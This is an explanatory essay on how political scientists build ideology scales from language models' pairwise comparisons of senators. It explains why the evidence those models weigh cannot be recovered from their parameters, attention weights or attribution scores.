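# How language models weigh textual evidence when they compare two things, and why the weighting is hard to see

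## What a comparative prompt measures, and what "weighing evidence" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Since about 2023, some political scientists have used these models as measuring instruments. They give a model the names of two politicians, ask which is more liberal, and record the answer. A question that asks a model which of two items has more of some property is a comparative prompt. With enough answers, a fairly simple statistical method can place every politician on one scale.

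In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGPT-3.5 for the US Senate of 2019 to 2021. They ran each of the 5,151 possible pairs of 102 senators three times. When they asked about Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Cory Booker of New Jersey, both Democrats, the model named Markey as the more liberal and added paragraphs about climate policy, health care and criminal justice. The resulting scale agrees well with older scales of the same senators, but the researchers concede that "we do not know how the LLM weighs the underlying textual information".

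The model's training text included Wikipedia and a large crawl of the web, so it presumably included news stories about Markey, blog posts, reports of his votes, and perhaps ideology scores that political scientists had published for him. Nobody can say how much each of these affected the verdict.

That gap matters because the weights determine what the scale measures. Ideology is a latent position, which researchers can't observe directly and have to estimate from other evidence. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, sorts the usual evidence into behaviour (votes, the wording of speeches) and perception (how donors, activists or surveyed officials see a politician), and places language-model scales much closer to perception. A scale built from a model's answers measures conduct in the Senate if those answers depend mainly on voting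 records, and reputation if they depend mainly on press coverage. The two agree for most senators but differ for someone like Bernie Sanders, whose occasional votes against the Democrats pull him towards the centre of a vote-based scale, while newspapers describe him as the left edge of the chamber.

### How a language model produces an answer

*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next word given the words before it. That is close to a full description of what the model computes. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

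The probabilities come from a neural network, which is a very long chain of additions and multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. GPT-3, the network underneath ChatGPT-3.5, has 175 billion of them. They stay fixed while people use the model, so a question about Markey and a request for a soup recipe run through the same parameters. The two prompts produce different activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt.

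Attention lets one part of the prompt affect the processing of another. At each token, the network computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point and mixes in information from them in proportion. By the end of the senator question, the activations can therefore combine the two names with the words "more liberal". Attention runs only over the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far, so attention weights are not the weights of the evidence. If the prompt consists of two names and a question, for example, the network has no newspaper article to attend to.

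Any influence the articles had came earlier, during training. The parameters begin as random numbers. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, checks how much probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters very slightly to make those tokens more probable. It then repeats this with another stretch of text. An article about Markey changes billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and millions of later texts change them again. The program keeps no record of which text caused which change.

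*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Unusually, their developers published all of the training data, which many developers keep private even when they publish a model's parameters. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the smaller model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 23.7 terabytes, in the first stage alone. That is roughly 850 tokens per parameter, so the network cannot store most of the text word for word, let alone record which page led to each adjustment of its parameters.

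After the first stage, developers tune the model on far smaller collections of text. For the Olmo 3 family, this later tuning used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the amount used in the first stage. For ChatGPT, it included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst and an algorithm changes the parameters to make the preferred kinds of output more likely. This tuning turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it may also affect how the program answers awkward questions. When Wu and colleagues asked which of two conservative Republicans was more liberal, ChatGPT often replied that neither was, so for Republican pairs they asked which senator was more *conservative*. We can't tell from the answer alone whether that habit came from the annotators' rankings or from the way people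 write about Republicans on the web.

Researchers extract the verdict in two ways. If they run the model themselves, they can look at the probability it gives to each of the two possible answers. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who can we trust?*, and note that it does not work for closed models, which do not expose the raw scores behind the probabilities. The other way is to let the model write its answers and then count the verdicts. Wu and colleagues let ChatGPT write its paragraphs, then used another prompt to extract the winner's name, with a tie where the text favoured neither senator.

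A probability of 0.8 for Markey is the output of the model's whole computation, and it could come from one source that strongly favours him or from a thousand that slightly favour him. It therefore does not mean that four fifths of the evidence favours him.

### From verdicts to a scale

The usual tool for turning verdicts into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which is far older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item *i* gets one number, its scale value $\lambda_i$. The model assumes that the log-odds of *i* beating *j* equal the difference between the two scale values:

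$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

Here "beats" means only that the language model names *i* as having more of the property.

Suppose a language model names A over B in 75% of its answers, and B over C in 75%. Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, for both pairs. The gap between A and C must then be about 2.20, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. The odds multiply along the chain (3 × 3 = 9). Hamilton and colleagues call this property the transitivity of odds, and one can derive the whole statistical model from it.

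A program searches for the scale values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only the differences between values matter, since adding 5 to every senator's value changes no prediction. Wu and colleagues therefore fixed one senator, Lisa Murkowski, as the reference point, then rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. They counted a tie as half a win for each side.

A prompt can also ask for a rating instead of a comparison. O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-4 to rate Sanders on a scale from -10 to +10 and got a range of -6 to -8. Wu prefers pairs because each question sets the model a single task and the result does not depend on how the model interprets a "-6". *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that, with human annotators, comparisons have measured some social-science concepts more reliably than direct ratings, but it also notes that studies of language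 models too often test one method without using the other as a baseline.

The assumption behind the scale can fail. If the model instead names C over A in 60% of its answers about the same three items, then A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No three numbers can reproduce that pattern. With equally many comparisons for each pair, the best fit shrinks both gaps from 1.10 to about 0.20. It predicts that A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, but in the model's answers A beat B 75% of the time and C 40% of the time. The fit still ranks A, B and C, so a reader who sees only the scale can't tell that the model's preferences form a cycle. Qian and colleagues looked for such cycles in eight fairly small open models that compared news summaries. The more cycles a model had, the better a fit using only the winners generally did relative to one using the model's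 probabilities.

Order of mention causes a different problem. A model may pick Markey with probability 0.7 when his name comes first, but 0.5 when Booker's does. Qian and colleagues average the two probabilities, here to 0.6, before they fit anything. Averaging balances the effect of order across the pair, but order still affected each individual answer.

A model that is too consistent also causes problems. If it always names A over B, B over C and A over C, the data determine the ranking but not the distances, and the best-fitting gaps grow without limit. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite values: however one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once. Statistical corrections can keep the numbers finite anyway, and the senator study used one, but the information about how far apart two senators are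 comes from upsets and ties.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the record of which item beat which. If one language model's answers depended entirely on voting records and another's entirely on newspaper profiles, but both gave the same verdicts, they would get the same scale. Even careful fitting cannot recover how much weight each language model gave to each kind of evidence, because the verdicts don't contain that information.

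### Evidence in the parameters and evidence in the prompt

Text can affect a model's answer by shaping the model's parameters during training or by appearing in the prompt.

The senator study relies almost entirely on what the model's parameters hold. Each prompt gave two names with party and state, in the form "(D-MA)", and asked for a verdict "based on past voting records and statements", but the researchers did not supply any of those records or statements. The instruction may change the answer, though nothing guarantees that it makes the answer depend more on votes than on gossip. The party label is itself rather strong evidence, so even this prompt does not test the parameters alone.

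Wu used the same design for 123 US federal agencies, with three models whose parameters are public. He asked which agency "is perceived to be" more liberal, so the question at least matches the kind of evidence he expects the models to have learned from.

O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score senators both ways, first by name and then from the text of their tweets, which was included in the prompt. In a trial with GPT-4, the model gave a tweet demanding action on climate change a score between -3 and -5, but declined to score one that only announced a run for re-election. When the training text may contain very little about members of a parliament, Wu and colleagues suggest comparing their campaign material or tweets instead of their names. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers also uses text in its prompt, since the pages it retrieves become part of that prompt.

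Text supplied in the prompt is much easier to study than text seen in training. A researcher can delete a tweet from the prompt and ask again a minute later, whereas deleting an article from the training data means training the model again. But the model still uses its parameters to read the tweet, and it may recognise the author from the style or may have seen the same tweet in training. O'Hagan and Schein worried about that last possibility, so they also tested the models on scenes and characters they had invented. The models still gave sensible readings of the characters' politics, so they can probably do more than repeat judgements stored for familiar texts. This leaves open how stored knowledge and supplied text combine when both are present.

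### Three questions about weight

People use "How does the model weigh the evidence?" to ask at least three different questions, and an answer to one can be useless for the others. In all three, the weight of something is how much the model's answer depends on it, and nobody can put a number on that until they define "depends."

One question is how much a training source, such as Wikipedia, a newspaper's archive or a table of published ideology scores, counted towards the verdict on Markey. Roughly, that means whether the verdict would differ if that text had been missing from the training data. Wu and colleagues say they do not know.

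Another question is which passages in a prompt influenced the answer. If the prompt contains ten tweets by each senator, for example, we can ask which of the twenty did. The question hardly arises when the prompt contains only two names.

The senators also have attributes, such as party, home state or a vote on a particular bill. A cue is any feature of the items or of the question's wording that may sway the answer, even if it isn't evidence of anything. Fame is a cue, and so is being named first. A model could rely heavily on either, and "weighing evidence" would then overstate what it does.

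Suppose the model names Markey because he co-wrote the Green New Deal resolution, which ChatGPT did mention in its answer. That attribute then has a large weight. But thousands of web pages report it, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably change nothing, so each source has a weight near zero. Someone who examined only sources would wrongly conclude that nothing mattered much. Examining only attributes would identify the deciding factor but not where the model learned about it. A long encyclopedia article, by contrast, might have a large weight because it supplies forty small facts, none of which would appear in a list of important attributes.

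The same confusion arises inside the prompt. If deleting one tweet flips the verdict, the tweet clearly mattered, but the deletion alone can't show whether it mattered because of the policy it argues for, a hashtag that gives away the party, or its position at the end.

Even a well-chosen question about a single attribute must specify which comparisons it covers. Party alone could decide nearly every comparison between a Democrat and a Republican, but it can't help decide between Markey and Booker, who are both Democrats. The average weight of party over all 5,151 pairs would fall somewhere between these extremes and might describe hardly any actual comparison.

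## Why the weights cannot be read from the network

A researcher can't find out what counted towards the verdict on Markey by inspecting the network's parameters, even though anyone can download them for some models. People usually give four reasons: training keeps no record of its sources, single units in the network serve many concepts, a source's influence changes with the question, and companies keep the relevant files private. All four are true, though some matter more than others. Even if none of them applied, "weight" would still be ambiguous, because it can stand for several different numbers.

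### What the parameters leave out

How much an article about Markey changes the parameters depends on what the parameters already were. If the network has already seen the same facts fifty times, it gives the article's words a high probability, so the article changes the parameters less than it would have if it had come first. Even a developer who logged every update could not read from the log how much weight the article has in today's answer, because the effect of each change depends on all the changes that came after it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

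This shows that the parameters contain no ledger of sources. It doesn't show that the weight of an article is unknowable. One could train the model again without the article and compare the answers, which is a perfectly clear experiment and, for a large model, an absurdly expensive one. (Influence functions are an attempt to estimate the result without the retraining.)

The network's parameters are hard to read as weights on attributes because neurons rarely stand for a single attribute. A neuron is one of the network's basic units and outputs a single number. If one neuron stood for "Democrat" and another for "voted for the climate bill", we could look up how strongly each affects the verdict. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names, depending on context. The strength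 of a connection from that neuron is not the weight of any one attribute.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) develops. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three features. To check for a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks then set negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are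 present together, the readings after this step are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each of the two features looks half as strong as it is.

The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. It is less certain how well this picture fits real language models, because *Toy Models of Superposition* used small artificial networks. The paper describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but the geometry as much less certain to. It does note that neurons in the early layers of language models often respond to many unrelated things.

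Superposition is a good reason not to read a network one neuron at a time, though it may still be possible to find the directions and read those. But even a complete dictionary of directions would list only attributes, so we could not tell from a direction for "Democrat" whether it came from Wikipedia or a newspaper.

The dependence on the question is easier to deal with. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the common practice of deleting random parts of a prompt and fitting a surrogate model, a simple regression that predicts how each deletion changes the probability of the answer. The regression's coefficients serve as weights, but only for that prompt and answer, so each new example needs its own regression. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) gives a document a value that also depends on the query, and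 on what the other retrieved documents already supply. The Senate study would therefore have 5,151 sets of weights, which a researcher can still average if she says which pairs she included.

Nobody can look up how much weight Olmo 3 gives a newspaper article, even though its developers published its parameters and full training data. Secrecy makes most leading commercial models even harder to study. Their makers keep the parameters and full training data private, as OpenAI has done with GPT-3.5, so outsiders can't retrain the models or inspect their activations.

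### Two sources and one answer

Suppose the files were all public and retraining were free. We would still have to decide what to compute. The obvious choice is the leave-one-out weight: remove a source and see what changes. *Data Shapley* (2019) writes it as

$$\phi_i = V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D$ is the full set of sources and $V$ measures how well a model trained on them performs. For a verdict, let $V$ be 1 if the model names Markey and 0 if it doesn't.

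Suppose an encyclopedia article and a newspaper profile report the same decisive fact, and either one is enough for the model to name Markey. If we remove one, the other still supplies the fact and the answer stays the same. Each source therefore has a leave-one-out weight of 0, even though removing both would change the answer. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) raises the same problem about paying copyright owners, since leave-one-out scores would give almost nothing to two owners who hold nearly identical data.

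The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, spreads the credit differently. Imagine adding the sources one at a time, and write down how much each one changes $V$ when it arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of sources and $S$ is the set of sources that come before $i$ in a given order. With two interchangeable sources, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets one half.

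If the answer requires both sources, the source added last contributes 1, so each source's Shapley value is again one half. Leave-one-out now gives each source 1, because removing either one eliminates the answer.

| What the answer needs | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both sources | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Only A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Neither source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

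Leave-one-out can't tell a redundant source from an irrelevant one. The Shapley value can, but it gives the same result whether the sources can replace each other or only work together. Which failure is worse depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose she worries that the model merely repeats a published table of ideology scores. If copies of the table are all over the web, removing the original won't change the verdict, so leave-one-out will give it a weight of 0 and falsely reassure her, even though it seems to test exactly what she wants to know.

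A serious argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the weights add up to the total effect, sources that always contribute equally get equal weights, a source that never contributes gets zero, and the weights for a sum of two quantities are the sums of the separate weights. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) questions whether all four are needed. Dropping the requirement that weights add up to the total allows a family of rules, including the Banzhaf value, which averages a source's contribution over all sets of other sources, counting each set equally. The choice of rule changes the weights, and nothing inside the network determines which rule is right. With three interchangeable sources, the Shapley value gives each one third and the Banzhaf value gives each one quarter. With a thousand, Shapley gives each a thousandth, Banzhaf gives each a negligible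 weight, and leave-one-out gives each exactly 0.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking of the sources. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on eight points, most of them in clusters of similar points. Leave-one-out gave weight only to the one isolated point. The Shapley value gave every point some weight, but less to those in larger clusters. Under the Shapley value, a lone web page can therefore outrank each of a thousand pages that all report another, equally useful fact.

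Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for training data. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) notes that the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of data points. Twenty tweets in a prompt have 1,048,576 subsets, and for training documents each subset requires another training run. Existing approximations sample some of the orders in which data can be added and stop adding data once further items change the result little.

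Ordinary documents repeat facts often enough to mislead tests that remove a single passage. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long reports included in a model's prompt. One report gives the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" in four places, twice on page 7 and twice on page 34, but a benchmark lists only one of them as the evidence. The researchers took questions that each of four models had answered correctly and masked the listed passage. When copies remained elsewhere, between 76% and 94% of the answers survived, depending on the model. When the researchers masked every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% survived. A test that removed one passage would have missed the dependence on the fact for 41% to 56% of the answers. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the gap is large for all four.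 Yuan and colleagues add that masking all the copies shows that the answer depends on the fact, but can't show which copy the model used.

### Attention weights are a different kind of weight

Attention weights are the one set of weights that a researcher can read directly from a network, at least if she runs it herself. When a prompt contains ten tweets by each senator, these weights assign a number to every word of every tweet. The numbers are not necessarily the weights of the evidence.

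Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading on older networks that processed a text word by word in both directions and then used attention to combine the results. The networks were trained to classify film reviews, news stories and hospital records, among other tasks. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much deleting the word changes the output, and how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's representation. The attention weights agreed only weakly with these measures. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.3 with deletion and 0.37 with sensitivity, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts, it was close to zero for some classes. In a much simpler network that handled each word separately, the correlation with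 sensitivity on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that each word's representation in the more complex network already contains information from its neighbours, so attention to a word is also attention to the words around it.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but they found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if attention to "waste" explains the prediction, it's odd that attention to "was" gives the same one. They did find exceptions, such as diabetes records, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and changing the weights changed the prediction.

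Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to this second experiment. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had substituted different weights separately for each review, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

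Their own tests supported this. On some tasks, a network with equal attention to every word did about as well as the normal one, so those tasks could hardly show whether attention explains anything. They also trained whole networks to make the usual predictions with unusual attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights could not differ from the ordinary ones as much as Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones, so the ordinary weights contained some information about which words matter. On the anaemia records, however, the unusual weights worked as well as the ordinary ones.

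The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and they conceded that their own results should give pause to anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. The correlations are the more relevant result for someone who asks what would happen if a tweet were missing, but they aren't decisive, because deletion has the two-source problem. If a review calls a film "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word may change nothing, so a network that attends to both would look wrong by that standard.

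It is also unclear how far these findings apply to modern chatbots. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used classifiers rather than models that generate text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with unusual attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get clearly different weights. A question with two possible answers, such as "Markey or Booker?", is probably more like the classification tasks, since many combinations of weights can lead to the same answer.

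Attention weights alone can't show how much a word affects the result, because the effect also depends on what the word contributes. Suppose the network gives 90% of its attention to a word that contributes 0 to Markey's score, and 10% to a word that contributes 5. The whole effect, 0.5, comes from the word with little attention. A real model repeats this step in many layers, each with many sets of attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that plain averages over all these sets are unreliable, but that a combination trained to predict the effects of deletions can work well.

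### Many explanations that fit equally well

A more ambitious approach is to work out the whole procedure by which a network reaches its answer. If we knew the procedure, we could presumably see what role each attribute plays, but this assumes that there is a single procedure to find.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked the assumption on networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods give the same outputs, but only the first computes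 whether both inputs are 1.

The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed its circuits (subsets of neurons and connections) and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of the neurons in each circuit and found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two logical procedures for XOR and looked for parts of the network that behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps, even when they changed the activations by hand. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. By these standards, there is no single answer to whether the network "uses" the fact that both inputs are on.

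When the researchers enlarged the networks' layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the candidates to one.

These results come from toy networks, and there is some reason to think that language models could have fewer competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, and a language model uses the same parameters for far more than six tasks. But the decline levelled off after four tasks, and in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers hold that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

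They also discuss a reply that doesn't depend on scale, which is that an explanation may not need to be unique. It may be enough that it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and this rarely troubles them.

I think this reply is right for many uses of a measuring instrument. A political scientist who can predict how the scale shifts when she hides the party labels doesn't need to know that her explanation is the only one. But two explanations that make the same predictions about every senator tested so far may make different ones about the members of another parliament, so she would still have to test those members.

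### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Many researchers compute one score per attribute instead of tracing the model's internal procedure. SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients both work this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such scores can be useless for predicting whether the output would change if an attribute were slightly different.

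The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, two properties that seem desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of the attributes' separate effects, each attribute's score depends only on its own effect.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose it rates senators from 0 to 10 using only the share of their votes that were liberal. Completeness requires that input's score to equal the senator's rating minus the average rating. A senator with 60% liberal votes and an average rating therefore gets a score of 0, even if a few more liberal votes would change the rating a lot. If another model rates everyone between 50% and 70% at 8, and its average rating is 5, the same senator gets a score of 3, even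 though a few votes more or less would not change the rating.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises with many inputs. For any behaviour near the case in question and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about that behaviour. The rate at which a test correctly detects an effect and the rate at which it correctly rules one out add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin toss also achieves.

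The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it needs inputs that can take more than a few values, so it does not cover a yes-or-no attribute such as party. It also shows only that the scores are not guaranteed to work, not that they always fail. In experiments on eight datasets, however, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on trained neural networks. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

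*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when attributes are correlated, separate scores can fail even for very simple functions, and that scores for whole groups of attributes can succeed where individual scores fail. This fits the case of the two sources, where the article and the profile have a clear joint weight of 1 however we divide it between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct testing rather than a better score. The user states exactly which change she cares about, makes it, and reruns the model as many times as needed. The researchers used this method to establish the correct answers in their own experiments, with 20 copies of each case that differed in only one attribute.

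## Comparing the model's scale with existing scales

Political scientists were placing US senators on scales long before language models existed, and they know what information went into each scale. Some use votes, some use campaign donations, and at least one uses the opinions of party activists. If the scale built from ChatGPT's answers resembles one of these more than the others, that seems to be a clue to what the answers depend on. Researchers who use comparative prompts rely heavily on this comparison, which takes little work because it needs only the finished scales.

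### A scale built from votes

The usual benchmark is DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of a statistical model that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published in 1985. It uses only recorded votes to place every senator at a point on a line. Each vote has two points on the same line, one for the result if the bill passes and one for the result if it fails, and a senator is more likely to vote for the nearer one. A program estimates all these points by searching for the positions that make the actual record of yeas and nays most probable, much as a Bradley-Terry fit does with verdicts. Senators who nearly always vote together end up close together. The calculation doesn't use the content of the bills, so researchers have to look at the result and decide which end to call liberal.

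Wu and colleagues compared this scale with the answers of ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. For pairs of Republicans, they had asked who was more conservative, so combining the answers requires counting the Republican ChatGPT did not name as the more liberal one. That is reasonable, but it assumes that ChatGPT would name that same Republican if asked who was more liberal. Loyalty to Donald Trump, for example, might affect its answers about who is more conservative but not its answers about who is more liberal.

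The resulting scale correlates with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967. Party alone could account for much of this, because the prompt states each senator's party and about half of the 5,151 pairs cross party lines. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the average Democrat and the average Republican are 0.8 apart on DW-NOMINATE, and that senators typically differ from their own party's average by 0.15. A scale that gives every Democrat 0 and every Republican 1 would then correlate with DW-NOMINATE at about 0.94, though it contains no information about individual senators beyond their party.

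The correlations within each party are much more informative, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Squaring them shows that the two scales share about 70% of their variation among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. The correlation was bound to drop somewhat within parties, since the same amount of error matters more among senators who are close together. But ChatGPT clearly distinguished between members of the same party, in rough agreement with their votes.

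It isn't clear why the Republicans fit less well. The changed question may be part of the reason. Reputation and votes may also differ more among Republicans, since a senator who votes with the party but quarrels publicly with its president could look conservative in the roll calls and moderate in the newspapers. O'Hagan and Schein found a similar difference with another method, in which GPT-3.5 scored senators' tweets. The scores for Democrats matched the ones the model had given them by name, but the scores for Republicans matched only after the prompt asked the model to show its reasoning before scoring.

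### What repeated answers add

Wu and colleagues report that their three runs correlate at 0.997. ChatGPT's answers were therefore very stable, but they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

Repetition also causes a problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every answer as independent evidence, like another game between the same two chess players. If ChatGPT would name Markey over Booker every time, the second and third answers add no information to the first. But a researcher who enters all three as independent results gets standard errors that are smaller by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so the scale looks more precise than it is.

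The fitted distances can also change when the model's ranking doesn't. When a model always ranks A over B over C, the researcher needs a correction to keep the gaps finite, and a simple one adds half a win to each side of every pair. With that correction, the fitted gap between neighbours rises from about 0.76 with one answer per pair to about 1.42 with three identical answers per pair.

Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, as the senator study did, removes the doubling, and both fits become 1, 0.5 and 0. But B would land at 0.5 whether B was almost as liberal as A or almost as conservative as C, because the verdicts would be the same. When every item is compared with every other equally often, the fitted values depend only on how many comparisons each item wins. If the answers are also perfectly consistent, the number of wins gives only the item's rank. A senator's place on the scale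 then shows how many colleagues ChatGPT put on either side, and two senators with similar views can look far apart because many others lie between them. Near-identical repeat runs do little to correct this, since they add few new upsets.

Researchers can avoid counting repeated answers as separate evidence by keeping one verdict per pair. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, ranked European parties this way. They asked GPT-3.5 each question seven times and kept the most common answer. Repeated answers agreed up to 93% of the time. Keeping one verdict prevents the repeats from making the error bars too narrow, but it discards the frequencies, so a party that wins four times out of seven counts the same as one that wins all seven. The Bradley-Terry model needs those frequencies to estimate the distance between two parties.

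### Votes, donations and activists

If ChatGPT had memorised DW-NOMINATE, the scale based on votes, the high correlation would mean little. Wu and colleagues therefore added two other scales, one based on campaign donations and one based on how party activists perceive the senators. All the scales correlate strongly with one another, so they computed partial correlations. To get the one for votes, you predict both ChatGPT's scale and the vote scale from the other two, then correlate the prediction errors. The result shows whether senators who are more liberal than predicted on the vote scale are also more liberal than predicted on ChatGPT's.

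| Existing scale | Partial correlation with ChatGPT's scale |
|---|---|
| Activists' perceptions | 0.621 |
| Roll-call votes | 0.441 |
| Campaign donations | 0.300 |

The researchers take their results as a sign that the model combines information from many texts and doesn't repeat one existing measure. The results support part of this interpretation. If ChatGPT's scale were DW-NOMINATE plus random mistakes, it would be unrelated to the activists' scale once votes were held constant, but the table shows 0.621 for that relationship. Likewise, if it were a noisy copy of the activists' scale, it would be unrelated to votes once the activists' scale was held constant.

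Even this calls for some caution, because the activists' scale also comes from pairwise comparisons, and such a scale can stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others. Partial correlations assume straight-line relationships, so if two scales curve in the same way relative to the vote scale, the shared curve shows up as agreement between them.

The table can't show that the model relies mainly on activists' opinions, then on votes, and a little on donor behaviour. A model that copies activists' opinions can produce exactly the same numbers as one that has only seen the news that shapes those opinions.

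A small example with only votes and activists makes this concrete. Let $V$ be a senator's voting record and $S$ everything else that affects a reputation, such as speeches and public quarrels. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. News coverage reflects both, so $N = V + S$. Activists follow the news and make some errors, so their scale is $A = N + u$, where the errors $u$ also have a variance of 1. Now take two language models:

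$$L_{\text{news}} = N + w \qquad\qquad L_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}V + w'$$

The news model had no access to the activists' scores. The copying model averages two published scales and uses no news. Let the random errors $w$ have variance 0.5 and $w'$ variance 1.

| | News model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with votes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with activists | 0.73 | 0.73 |
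| Partial correlation with votes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Partial correlation with activists | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Effect of removing the activists' scores from training | None | Scale changes |

The match is exact, so a larger sample of senators wouldn't help to tell the models apart. Only the last row distinguishes them, and getting the values in that row requires an experiment on the training data. The activists' scores have no weight in the news model under the leave-one-out definition, even though they have the highest partial correlation.

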